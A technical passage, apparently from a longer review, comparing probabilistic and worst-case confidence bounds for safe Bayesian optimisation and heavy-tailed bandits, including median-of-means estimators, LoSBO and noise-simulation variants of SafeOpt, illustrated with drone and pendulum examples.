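| 10 | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.100 |

After ten readings, the worst-case limit is smaller than all the probabilistic limits. The probabilistic limits assume that errors average to zero, but they also have to hold at many settings and in every round, so the assumption does not yet make them smaller than the worst-case limit. After 100 readings it does, and the worst-case limit does not improve any further.

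The easiest case for the product bound is flying at only one setting, because the determinant grows faster when flights are spread out. Teutsch and colleagues instead tested up to 1,000 settings drawn at random in one to three dimensions, with errors of at most 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Their intervals covered a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and the advantage grew with the dimension. The Bernstein limit was tighter than the Hoeffding limit mainly in one dimension with many readings, where no single reading has much weight.

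### Certifying a pendulum

Reed and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in a similar way, but for one setting at a time. Their interval has half-width

$$\sigma_t(x)\sqrt{B^2 - c^*} + m\,\|h_t(x)\|_2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

The number $c^*$ is the smallest value of $(y-v)^\top(K_t+\rho^2I)^{-1}(y-v)$ over all error vectors $v$ whose entries are at most $m$ in absolute value. It measures how much of the permitted complexity $B^2$ is needed to produce the readings. The remainder limits how far $f$ can deviate elsewhere.

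They then bounded the probability that a system leaves its safe limits when its dynamics are known only from data. The state $x$ changes at each time step to $f(x)$ plus a bounded random disturbance. They look for a barrier function, a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most $\eta$ at the start. If its expected value rises by at most $g$ per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps is at most $\eta + gN$. Since $f$ is unknown, the limit on this rise must hold for every value of $f$ inside the interval, so wide intervals give weak bounds.

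For a simulated inverted pendulum, the probabilistic interval certified a safety probability of 0.999 over one step. The worst-case version of the interval, described below, certified 0.923, and an older worst-case bound by Hashimoto and colleagues certified 0.499. For a linear system with four state variables, the corresponding figures were 0.999, 0.827 and 0.749. Over ten steps, the pendulum's certified safety probability was still 0.999 with the probabilistic interval, while the older bound gave no guarantee. With the worst-case version, the barrier's growth of 0.077 per step leaves a certified probability of about 0.23 after ten steps.

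The proof does not quite establish the 95% confidence stated for the probabilistic certificates. The interval holds with 95% probability at each state separately, but the barrier needs it to hold at all states at once. To cover a whole region, Reed and colleagues take the largest half-width in it, but the interval can still fail at different states for different data sets. For this reason, Teutsch and colleagues do not count the bound as uniform. The worst-case certificates do not have this problem.

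The same caution applies to the comparison of widths. For a linear system with two state variables and the standard squared-exponential kernel, the probabilistic interval was on average about 15 times narrower than Chowdhury and Gopalan's (0.50 against 7.53, with an actual error of about 0.1 or less). But the older interval covers all states simultaneously, and its theorem requires the model to assume a noise variance slightly above 1, although the noise never exceeded 0.1.

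Reed and colleagues assume the data were collected beforehand. They suggest that the bound extends to data gathered along the way if each error is independent of the history. That condition is not enough for safe exploration, as the coin-flip example in the first section shows.

### Errors that may not average to zero

Suppose the engineer knows only that no error exceeds $m$. The errors may have a bias, depend on one another or vary with the setting. The largest possible value of the weighted sum is then $m\sum_i |h_i(x)|$, which occurs when every error has size $m$ and the sign of its weight. Replacing the Hoeffding term by this sum gives the worst-case interval of Reed and colleagues:

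$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \sigma_t(x)\sqrt{B^2 - c^*} + m\sum_i |h_i(x)|.$$

The inequality involves no probability. It holds for every list of settings and every list of errors within the limit, so it does not matter how the algorithm chose the settings or whether the errors react to its choices. It also holds at all settings and in all rounds without dividing the failure probability, so SafeOpt can intersect intervals from different rounds without risk.

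This interval is valid but wider than it has to be, because it bounds the effect of the noise and the complexity of $f$ separately. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, start from perfect readings, where the argument is short. Let $\bar s$ be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the readings, and let $P(x)$ be the posterior standard deviation at $x$ for $\rho = 0$. If a function also has to take the value $f(x)$ at the new setting $x$, its smallest possible squared norm rises to

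$$\|\bar s\|^2 + \frac{(f(x)-\bar s(x))^2}{P(x)^2}.$$

The true function passes through all these points and has norm at most $B$, so this quantity is at most $B^2$. Solving for the error gives $|f(x)-\bar s(x)| \le P(x)\sqrt{B^2 - \|\bar s\|^2}$.

With noisy readings the bound needs three additions, because the errors distort the norm of $\bar s$, the estimate smooths the readings instead of passing through them, and the errors shift the curve through the readings by up to $m\sum_i |(K_t^{-1}k_t(x))_i|$. This shift can grow with more data. A straight line through readings at time constants of 0.90 and 0.91 seconds magnifies errors by a factor of up to 21 when it is extended to 0.80, and a curve through closely spaced points behaves similarly. In one experiment, increasing the readings from 20 to 100 reduced the average width of one bound from 1.20 to 0.73 and of the other from 1.35 to 0.74,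 but both became wider at the ends of the range.

Maddalena and colleagues also compared 625 readings on an even grid with 625 at random locations, with errors of at most 0.5. The average error bound was 2.10 for the grid and 3.60 for the random locations. Adding 44 readings along the boundary to the random ones lowered the bound to 2.66. A safe explorer cannot do this, because its readings cluster inside the safe set and it needs the bound just outside, where it has no readings yet. It can still intersect each new interval with the old one, so that added data never widen the interval.

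### The tightest possible interval

Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, avoid the separate additions by asking directly for the largest value that $f(x)$ could have. They maximise $f(x)$ over all functions with norm at most $B$ that pass within $m$ of every reading. The smallest value gives the lower end. This looks like a search over infinitely many dimensions, but only the values of $f$ at the measured settings and at $x$ matter. If $c$ is the vector of values at the measured settings and $c_x$ the value at $x$, the problem becomes

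$$\max\; c_x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{bmatrix} c\\ c_x\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} K_+^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} c\\ c_x\end{bmatrix} \le B^2, \qquad |c_i - y_i| \le m \text{ for all } i,$$

where $K_+$ is the kernel matrix for the measured settings together with $x$. The problem is convex, and standard software can solve it.

No valid interval based on the same knowledge can be narrower, because some permitted function reaches each end. Each new reading only adds a constraint, so the interval never grows. In an example with 100 readings on a grid and $m = 1$, the average width along one slice of the domain was 8.93, compared with 21.13 for the closed-form bound. With readings at random locations, the widths were 18.96 and 34.62.

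The method also partly checks its own assumptions. If no function satisfies all the constraints, then $m$ or $B$ is too small or the kernel is wrong. Scharnhorst and colleagues note that this can happen when the noise limit comes from past data, and they advise raising the limit if it does. But an explorer may already have acted on the old limit by then, and even when some function satisfies the constraints, the limit may still be wrong.

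The cost is an optimisation problem for each end of the interval at each setting, with as many variables as there are measured settings. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, propose a cheaper bound based on the total energy of the errors, $\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 \le E$. For any $\tau > 0$, the two limits on $f$ and on the errors imply the single inequality

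$$\|f\|^2 + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2 \le B^2 + \frac{E}{\tau^2}.$$

The largest and smallest values of $f(x)$ under this one inequality have a closed form. They are

$$\mu_\tau(x) \pm \sigma_\tau(x)\sqrt{B^2 + \frac{E}{\tau^2} - y^\top(K_t+\tau^2I)^{-1}y},$$

with $\mu_\tau$ and $\sigma_\tau$ the usual posterior mean and standard deviation for $\rho = \tau$. The formula is valid for every $\tau$, and choosing the best $\tau$ separately for each end at each setting recovers the exact limits under the two original constraints. The search over infinitely many dimensions has become a search for one number, and stopping it early only makes the interval wider. If every error is at most $m$, the energy of $n$ errors is at most $nm^2$. Setting $\tau = m$ then gives the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues.

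Lahr and colleagues argue that the program of Scharnhorst and colleagues gives a valid result only when solved to optimality. This is true of the problem as written above, but Scharnhorst and colleagues also derive a dual version, for which any candidate solution gives a valid, though wider, interval. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in speed and in the width of their intervals.

The energy limit loses information about individual errors. With 100 readings and $m = 0.1$, the energy limit is 1, which permits a single error of size 1. The two bounds are equal for one reading, and the program gives the tighter bound for more than one. The theorem of Lahr and colleagues models the noise as a function of the setting, so it also requires all settings to be distinct, but SafeOpt often returns to the same setting.

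Lahr and colleagues compared their energy-based interval with Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic interval at 99% confidence, using random functions, errors of at most 0.01 and between 1 and 1,000 readings. With few readings, the energy-based interval was much narrower. After a certain number of readings it barely improved, while the probabilistic interval kept shrinking. The errors in this test averaged to zero, and Lahr and colleagues warn that the shrinking interval may be misleading when the errors do not.

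### The accuracy floor

Suppose the true safety value at a setting is 0.5, no error exceeds $m = 0.1$ in size, and the sensor always reads 0.1 too low. Every reading is then 0.4. A true value of 0.3 with a sensor that always reads 0.1 too high would produce the same readings, so no certificate that is valid in both cases can guarantee a value above 0.3. The readings are consistent with any value from 0.3 to 0.5, and repeating the measurement does not narrow this interval, which has width $2m$.

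Readings at other settings do not help either. Assume $k(x,x) = 1$ and compare the true function $f$ with

$$f' = f - 2m\,k(\cdot, x),$$

which dips below $f$ by $2m$ at $x$ and by less elsewhere. If the true function is $f$ and the error at each setting $x_i$ is $-m\,k(x_i,x)$, the reading is $f(x_i) - m\,k(x_i,x)$. If the true function is $f'$ and the error is $+m\,k(x_i,x)$, the reading is the same. Both sets of errors respect the limit, because $|k(x_i,x)| \le 1$. An explorer would see identical readings, make identical choices and never find out which function it is exploring.

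Knowing the norm of $f$ does not settle the matter. By the properties of the inner product,

$$\|f'\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 4m\,(f(x) - m),$$

so the alternative function is at most as complex as the true one whenever $f(x) \ge m$. In the example its squared norm is lower by 0.16. A known Lipschitz constant is no help either, since lowering the whole curve by $2m$ leaves all its slopes unchanged.

A setting outside the starting set whose true safety value is below $2m$ may therefore never be certified, however long the drone flies. For Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone, any valid $m$ is at least the errors' standard deviation of 0.1, so $2m$ would have been at least 0.2, or twice the typical safety margin. A worst-case guarantee could have confined the drone to its starting set.

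The floor describes the worst case, and random errors often do much better. Scharnhorst and colleagues point out that two readings at one setting with errors $+m$ and $-m$ determine $f$ exactly, because it must be their midpoint. With $n$ readings at one setting, $f$ must lie between the highest reading minus $m$ and the lowest reading plus $m$. If the errors are spread evenly between $-m$ and $m$, the average width of this range is $4m/(n+1)$, which is 0.013 for $m = 0.1$ and 30 readings. This width shrinks faster than the error of an average, which falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

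This depends on errors near the limit being common and the limit being tight. If the engineer assumes $m = 0.2$ but the errors never exceed 0.1, the range cannot become narrower than 0.2. If the limit is 0.1 but most errors are small, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the range is still about 0.07 wide after 1,000 readings. Under the zero-mean assumption, the product bound in the table gives a total width of about 0.026 for the effect of the noise.

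An engineer can also split the error into a bias of size at most $b$ and a random part that averages to zero. The interval then includes $b\sum_i|h_i(x)|$ for the bias and a probabilistic bound for the random part. The floor drops from $2m$ to $2b$, which is a large gain for a well-calibrated but noisy sensor.

### LoSBO: safety from a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit

All of the intervals so far need the norm bound $B$. Fiedler and colleagues regard $B$ as the main obstacle to using SafeOpt in practice, because an engineer can hardly derive it from what is known about a machine. They also found that the usual workaround, a fixed multiplier for the posterior standard deviation, can be dangerous. They generated a random function with norm 10, added normal errors with standard deviation 0.1 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with a multiplier of 2. In 2,862 runs it tried at least one unsafe setting.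 The multiplier was too small, since $B$ alone would have required at least 10. Heavy-tailed noise and a wrong Lipschitz constant can't explain the failures, because the errors were normal and SafeOpt had a valid constant computed from the true function.

Their remedy for the missing bound is an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It separates the two jobs that SafeOpt gives to the confidence interval, deciding what is safe and deciding what to try next. For safety, it uses only a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a noise limit $m$. A reading $y_i$ at $x_i$ proves that $f(x_i) \ge y_i - m$, and $f$ cannot fall faster than $L$, so a setting $x$ is safe if

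$$y_i - m - L\,|x_i - x| \ge 0 \quad\text{for some earlier flight } i.$$

The settings that pass this test join the safe set. The algorithm then uses the Gaussian process to choose among them, and the process's multiplier becomes an ordinary tuning parameter. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) stresses that users can change this multiplier freely without compromising safety.

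The first flight is in the starting set, which is safe by assumption. Every later flight is either in the starting set or at a setting whose safety follows from an earlier reading. So if $L$ and $m$ are valid, every flight is certain to be safe, however the errors depend on each other and however badly the Gaussian process describes $f$. A wrong kernel can then worsen performance but cannot cause a crash.

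If a drone has a true safety value of 0.3 at a time constant of 0.9 seconds, with $L = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, the reading lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting $m$ gives a lower bound on the safety value, which falls between 0.1 and 0.3. LoSBO divides this bound by $L$ to get a radius between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and certifies every time constant within that radius of 0.9 seconds. In the worst case, each flight enlarges the safe set by one step of the operation $R_\epsilon$ from the first section, with $\epsilon = 2m$. By the argument about the floor, no rule based on the same two assumptions can guarantee more.

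Fiedler and colleagues report that LoSBO was safe in experiments on synthetic functions and performed better than existing methods on several classes of them. Those methods include Real-β-SafeOpt, their own version of SafeOpt, which replaces the fixed multiplier with a theoretically valid one. Better performance is plausible because a valid multiplier is often so large that SafeOpt stops exploring, whereas LoSBO can use a small one. The experiments are less informative about how easily an engineer could find $L$ and $m$ for a real machine.

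*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) raises the objection that both constants are unknown in practice, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues accept that estimating $L$ from trials does not solve the problem, because those trials already have to be safe. They argue instead that a Lipschitz constant has a physical meaning, a maximum rate of change, which an engineer may know from the machine's design or from accurate simulations. The Lipschitz assumption is also formally weaker. For the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/\ell^2)$, a norm bound $B$ implies the Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2\,B/\ell$, but a Lipschitz constant implies no norm bound.

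The noise limit $m$ must be chosen with at least as much care, because LoSBO certifies settings from single readings without averaging them, and one error above $m$ can be enough to certify an unsafe setting. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 0.1 and the engineer sets $m = 0.2$, the chance that at least one of 30 readings is more than 0.2 too high is about 50%. With $m = 0.3$ the chance falls to 4%, but the floor rises to 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 that a drone would achieve without rotating. For sensor B from the previous section, scaled to the same standard deviation, the chance with $m = 0.3$ is about 19%.

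## What do median-of-means estimators add?

LoSBO needs a bound on every error, and heavy-tailed noise has none. An engineer who knows only that the errors have mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $s$ can still average repeated readings, but the interval around a plain average is very wide. For 30,000 simultaneous intervals, the factor from the first section is 775. Taking the median of several averages lowers it to about 21, using the same bound $s$.

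### Groups, averages and a median

The engineer takes $n$ independent readings at one setting $x$, splits them into $G$ groups of $N = n/G$ readings, averages each group and uses the median of the $G$ averages as the estimate $\hat\mu$. If $G$ is even, the median is the midpoint of the two middle averages.

The proof of its error bound is short. Each group average has a variance of at most $s^2/N$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses $f(x)$ by more than $2s/\sqrt N$ with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half of the groups do. Since the groups are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to $e^{-2G(1/2-1/4)^2} = e^{-G/8}$. With $G = 8\ln(1/\delta)$ groups, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

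$$|\hat\mu - f(x)| \le \frac{2s}{\sqrt N} = s\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the drone's true safety value at a time constant of 0.9 seconds is 0.05, and it has flown there 80 times. In one flight the sensor failed and the reading was 8 too high. The engineer splits the readings into 8 groups of 10, whose averages, in ascending order, are

$$0.03,\quad 0.04,\quad 0.04,\quad 0.05,\quad 0.05,\quad 0.06,\quad 0.08,\quad 0.85.$$

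The average of all 80 readings is 0.15, three times the true value, while the median of the group averages is 0.05. An error ten times as large would raise the overall average to 1.05 and leave the median unchanged. Such errors can move the median arbitrarily far only if they occur in at least four of the eight groups.

The table compares the factors that multiply $s/\sqrt n$ in the error bound. The last column gives the number of groups, which is also the minimum number of readings the proof requires.

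| Failure probability | Sub-Gaussian noise, average | Known variance, average | Known variance, median of means | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 32 | 15 | 56 |
| 5% split over 30,000 intervals | 5.3 | 775 | 21 | 107 |

For a single interval with a 5% failure probability, the median of means has a worse guarantee than the plain average. Its guarantee is better when the failure probability is below about 0.6%, as it is in safe exploration, where many intervals must hold at once. But at that level, the proof requires more readings at one setting than the 30 flights the drone made in total.

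The median also discards readings that would warn the engineer of danger. With the earlier sensor that almost always reads 0.4 at an unsafe setting, a single reading of $-499.6$ among 100 pulls the plain average far below zero, and the engineer will stop. With ten groups of ten, the median is still 0.4. If the engineer uses the true standard deviation of 15.8, the interval is valid because it extends 10 to either side, which is too wide to certify the setting. If the engineer wrongly assumes $s = 0.1$, the interval extends only 0.06 to either side, and the engineer certifies the unsafe setting. A correct value of $s$ is therefore more important when the estimator is robust to outliers, because the engineer is less likely to notice a mistake from the readings.

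### Infinite variance

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, extended the bound to noise for which only a moment of order $1+a$ is finite. If $E|\varepsilon|^{1+a} \le v$, the median of means satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat\mu \le f(x) + (12v)^{1/(1+a)}\left(\frac{16\ln(e^{1/8}/\delta)}{n}\right)^{a/(1+a)}.$$

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. The proof is the same as the one above, but uses a weaker inequality in place of Chebyshev's. The exponent $a/(1+a)$ determines how many more readings a more accurate estimate needs. Halving the error takes four times as many readings when $a=1$, eight times as many when $a=0.5$ and 32 times as many when $a=0.25$.

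The error of the plain average falls at the same rate in $n$ as that of median-of-means, but it depends much more strongly on the failure probability $\delta$, through a power of $1/\delta$ instead of a logarithm. Bubeck and colleagues show that no better proof can remove this dependence, using the example of a reading that is almost always zero and very rarely huge.

The median-of-means lemma is stated for any number of readings $n$, but its proof covers only $n \ge 16\ln(e^{1/8}/\delta)$, which means at least 50 readings when the failure probability $\delta$ is 5%. With fewer readings, the rule for choosing the number of groups gives too few for the median to be reliable at that level. With two readings it gives a single group, so the estimate is the plain average.

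Bubeck and colleagues also write that the median of means works without knowledge of a moment bound. This is true of the estimate, which the engineer can compute from the readings and $\delta$ alone. But the width of the interval around it depends on the bound $v$, and so does the index that their bandit algorithm uses to choose an option. By the theorem of Bahadur and Savage, no way of grouping the readings could avoid this.

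For symmetric noise, *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) combines median-of-means with resampling to build a bandit algorithm that needs neither the moment bound nor the order of the moment. The algorithm's regret guarantee matches that of Bubeck and colleagues up to a logarithmic factor.

When the variance is finite, Catoni's estimator, a kind of average that dampens extreme readings, has a factor of 2 where the proof above gives 5.7, but it has no guarantee when the variance is infinite. Truncating large readings also works, but its bound depends on the size of the readings, so adding a constant to $f$ changes the result, while the median-of-means bound depends only on the spread around $f(x)$.

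### From one setting to a whole function

Readings at different settings have different means, so an engineer cannot simply divide them into groups and average each group. Researchers first solved this problem for linear bandits, where each option has a known list of $d$ features $x$ and an average reward $\langle x, \theta\rangle$ for an unknown vector $\theta$. Functions in an RKHS are also linear in their features, though there may be infinitely many.

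The usual solution is to repeat each measurement. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier algorithm by Medina and Yang that plays an option many times, takes the median of means of its rewards and fits $\theta$ once to the results. When the variance is finite, the number of repeats grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, and regret grows like $T^{3/4}$.

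Shao and colleagues reversed the two steps. Their algorithm, MENU, plays each chosen option $G = \lceil 24\ln(eT/\delta)\rceil$ times and fits $\theta$ $G$ times, using the $j$-th reading of every option for the $j$-th fit. Each fit is close to $\theta$ with probability at least 3/4, so with high probability more than half of them are. Vectors have no obvious median, so MENU picks the fit with the smallest median distance to the others. This fit must be close to at least one of the fits near $\theta$, and therefore close to $\theta$ itself.

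MENU's regret grows like $T^{1/(1+a)}$, up to logarithms, and Shao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this power of $T$. With finite variance the rate is $\sqrt T$, as for sub-Gaussian noise. In their simulations with Student-t noise, MENU earned more than Medina and Yang's algorithm. However, with the 20,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.1$ used there, the formula requires 317 plays of each chosen option, which leaves room for only 63 decisions.

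Xue, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs*, simplified the last step. They do not look for one good fit, but take the median of the $G$ predictions separately for each option. This version carries over directly to the Gaussian-process estimate. If the drone has flown each of its settings $G$ times, the $j$-th readings form a data set with posterior mean $\mu^{(j)}(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\,y_i^{(j)}$. All $G$ data sets contain the same settings, so they share the noise weights $h_i(x)$ and differ only in their errors. For settings fixed in advance, the weighted sum of errors has a standard deviation of at most $s\|h_t(x)\|$, and the argument from the beginning of this section gives

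$$\big|f(x) - \operatorname{median}_j \mu^{(j)}(x)\big| \le B\,\tilde\sigma_t(x) + 2s\,\|h_t(x)\|$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-G/8}$. Covering more settings or more rounds then requires more repeats, while the formula for the width stays the same. Xue and colleagues' intervals have the same property. With finite variance, their multiplier contains no logarithm of the number of options or rounds, because the logarithm is in the number of repeats.

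### Repeating a safe setting

Repetition is easier to justify in safe exploration than in a bandit problem. Shao and colleagues point out that MENU requires an option to remain available until the algorithm has played it $G$ times, and each repeat of a poor option adds regret. By contrast, an engineer can test a drone at the same setting as often as they like. If the setting is safe, so are the repeats, which only take time, drain the battery and wear the drone.

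The repeats have to be independent, however. Bubeck and colleagues say that their proofs rely heavily on independence and that it is unclear whether similar results hold without it. A gust of wind can disturb several consecutive flights. This can spoil just one group if the engineer groups consecutive flights together, but many groups if the engineer interleaves them. A miscalibrated sensor spoils all groups equally, so taking the median does not correct the error.

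A harder problem is that the drone chooses its next setting from earlier readings. In MENU-style estimation, that choice depends on the errors in all $G$ data sets, so those errors are no longer independent across data sets once the later settings are known. The argument that fewer than half of the fits are bad then fails. Xue and colleagues state their interval for fixed options and independent rewards. They add a master algorithm that sorts the rounds into sets within which the rewards stay independent, and each estimate uses only one set. The master algorithm was designed to limit regret and does not account for which options are safe.

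### Phased elimination

The algorithm in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) avoids both the repeats and the dependence by working in phases. Before each phase, it fixes a probability distribution over the remaining options, then draws every setting in that phase independently from it.

The algorithm then converts each reading $y_i$ at a drawn setting $x_i$ into a reading for any other setting $x$:

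$$z_i(x) = x^\top A^{-1} x_i\, y_i, \qquad A = E[x_i x_i^\top] + \gamma I.$$

For $\gamma = 0$, the mean of $z_i(x)$ is exactly $\langle x,\theta\rangle$, wherever the drawn settings lie. For example, if the algorithm samples four unrelated settings equally often, a reading at $x$ is multiplied by four and a reading at any other setting is replaced by zero. The converted readings for one setting are independent and have the same mean, so an estimator for a single mean can be applied to them. A small positive $\gamma$ keeps $A$ invertible but introduces a bias.

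At the end of phase $\ell$, the algorithm drops every option whose estimate is more than $4\cdot 2^{-\ell}$ below the best, then halves the target error for the next phase. Each phase's estimates use only readings from that phase.

Median-of-means is only one possible estimator for the single mean in this method. Tajdini and colleagues write that a truncated mean, a median of means or Catoni's estimator would work, but they prove their theorem for the truncated mean. The proof requires only an error bound of the form given by Bubeck and colleagues, so a median of means should give the same rate with different constants.

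### The Matérn kernel

The conversion formula also works with kernels, and Tajdini and colleagues use it for the Matérn family, whose parameter $\nu$ sets how smooth the functions are. For $d$ tuning parameters they prove that regret grows like

$$T^{\,1-\frac{a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{2\nu}{2\nu+d}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is below 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1, so the average regret per round tends to zero however heavy the tails are within this class. The best earlier guarantee, from Chowdhury and Gopalan, often had an exponent of 1 or more, which is no guarantee at all. The table gives the exponents for $\nu = 2.5$, together with the lower bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved for any algorithm.

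| Tuning parameters | $a$ | Chowdhury and Gopalan | Tajdini and colleagues | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The claim of sublinear regret for every moment order therefore holds, but the algorithm takes $a$, $v$ and $T$ as inputs, and its constants are very large. For $a = 0.5$, the first phase requires $32^3 \cdot 2^3 \approx 262{,}000$ readings, times further factors above 1. Tajdini and colleagues tested the algorithm on linear functions with $a = 0.5$ and only 100,000 rounds, so they presumably used smaller constants. In 40 or more dimensions, its regret was similar to or lower than that of an older truncation method.

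### What is missing for a safe set

With probability at least $1 - 1/T$, Tajdini and colleagues' intervals hold for all active options in every phase. This is nearly the uniform guarantee that SafeOpt's proof needs. But in the first phase every option is active, and the algorithm samples from all of them. A drone would therefore fly with settings that nobody has certified as safe, possibly including some that make it crash.

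Restricting the draws to the safe set would solve this but weaken the estimates just outside it, where a safe explorer needs them. The bias at a setting $x$ is at most $B\sqrt{\gamma\, x^\top A^{-1} x}$. The square root is a posterior standard deviation, so this bound plays the same role as the unexplored part $B\tilde\sigma_t(x)$ in the first section. Just outside the safe set, the bound shrinks only as far as the kernel can carry information across the boundary. This problem doesn't arise in Tajdini and colleagues' regret analysis, because their algorithm can always sample the options it needs to estimate.

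No published algorithm appears to combine median-of-means with a SafeOpt-type safe set. Chowdhury and Gopalan suggested a median-of-means estimator for kernel functions as future work, but without a safety constraint. Tokmak et al. note that the methods of Bubeck et al., Shao et al., Tajdini et al., and Chowdhury and Gopalan do not account for constraints. The SafeOpt variant that Tokmak et al. propose uses noise bounds from simulation instead of a median.

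A simple combination would be easy to prove safe. It would work like the LoSBO algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues, with a batch of flights instead of a single one. In each round the drone flies $GN$ times at a setting $x_t$ that it has already certified, and the engineer computes the median of means $\hat\mu_t$ from this batch alone. A setting $x$ joins the safe set if

$$\hat\mu_t - \frac{2s}{\sqrt N} - L\,|x_t - x| \ge 0.$$

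The choice of $x_t$ may depend on all earlier readings, because the errors in the new batch are independent of them. The Lipschitz constant extends the bound to other settings without adding to the failure probability, so the engineer only has to divide that probability among the rounds.

For 30 rounds, a total failure probability of 5%, $s = 0.1$ and an accuracy of 0.05, the rule requires 52 groups of 16 readings, or 832 flights per round. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with an exact binomial calculation reduces this to 31 groups, or 496 flights. The plain average with Chebyshev's inequality would need 2,400 flights, and sub-Gaussian noise with $R = 0.1$ would need 57. The rule also discards readings from other settings, which a kernel estimate would use. Using them would require a median-of-means interval that is proven to stay valid when the drone chooses its settings based on earlier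 readings.

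## Which algorithms respect constraints under heavy-tailed noise?

The batch rule at the end of the last section is safe under heavy tails, but it needs hundreds of flights per round. Published algorithms avoid such large batches by assuming that the engineer can simulate the noise, restricting the problem to linear constraints, or accepting a limited number of unsafe trials.

### Simulating the noise

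Tokmak and colleagues keep the structure of SafeOpt but replace the sub-Gaussian parameter $R$ with a noise simulator. They assume the engineer can draw independent samples from the true noise distribution, which may have any tail. The engineer could, for example, program a Student-t distribution fitted to the sensor. As in SafeOpt, the algorithm needs the norm of $f$.

In round $t$ the computer draws $m_t$ simulated errors and takes the largest absolute value, $\bar e_t$, as a bound on the real error of that round. Two numbers control how many draws it needs. The real error may exceed a good bound with probability at most $\nu$. The draws may by bad luck produce a worse bound with probability at most $\kappa$ over the whole run, and round $t$ gets the share $\kappa_t = 6\kappa/(\pi^2t^2)$. If there is only one unknown function, the bound is too low only if all $m_t$ draws fall below the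 level that real errors exceed with probability $\nu$, so the condition is

$$(1-\nu)^{m_t} \le \kappa_t.$$

For $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the values used in all the paper's experiments, this requires 71 simulated errors in round 1 and 171 in round 200. A computer draws these in a fraction of a second.

The multiplier then combines the bounds from all rounds so far:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\lambda_t\,(\bar e_1^2 + \dots + \bar e_t^2)},$$

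where $\lambda_t$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K_t(K_t+\rho^2I)^{-1}$, a number just below 1. This formula comes from the product bound in the first section. That bound contains a rescaled length of the error vector, which is at most $\sqrt{\lambda_t}$ times its ordinary length, and the formula puts the simulated bounds in place of the unknown errors. The inequality is purely algebraic, so it holds even when the algorithm chooses settings from earlier readings.

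### Does the stated probability follow?

Tokmak and colleagues conclude that, with confidence $1-\kappa$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$. Their proof shows that the real error in each round exceeds its bound with probability at most $\nu$, then treats all the errors as lying within their bounds at once with probability at least $1-\nu$. But the multiplier uses every round's bound, and the chance that at least one bound fails grows with the number of rounds.

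A small example shows that the second step is invalid. Suppose a reading is exact with probability 0.95 and otherwise 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. A bound of zero in every round meets the per-round requirement, because the error exceeds it with probability 5%, less than $\nu = 0.1$. The multiplier is then $B$, the correct value for a perfect sensor. But the probability of at least one wrong reading in 30 flights is 79%, and a wrong reading can make the intervals miss $f$.

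The published algorithm would rarely return a bound of zero here, because its 71 simulated errors have a 97% chance of including at least one wrong reading. It is more cautious than its per-round guarantee requires. A variant that Tokmak (2026) presented in *Bayesian optimization and scenario programming for safe control parameter tuning* discards some of the largest simulated errors, so with many draws it would return a bound of zero in this example.

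The proof for the published algorithm relies on every real error staying within its bound, and we can calculate how often this happens. In each round, the real error and the $m_t$ simulated ones are $m_t+1$ independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is continuous, the real error is the largest with probability $1/(m_t+1)$. Multiplying the probabilities that it is not the largest in each round shows that all real errors stay within their bounds in about 77% of runs with 30 rounds and 26% of runs with 200 rounds, whatever the shape of the tails, whereas the paper's $\nu$ would imply 90%.

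The stated probability may still be correct, since the interval only requires the error vector to be shorter than the vector of bounds. With normal errors, a simulated bound is typically 2.5 to 3 standard deviations, so the sum of the squared bounds is usually more than six times the sum of the squared errors. The interval then still holds if one error exceeds its bound. This would need a different proof, and the argument is weakest in the early rounds, when there are few other bounds to offset an outlier.

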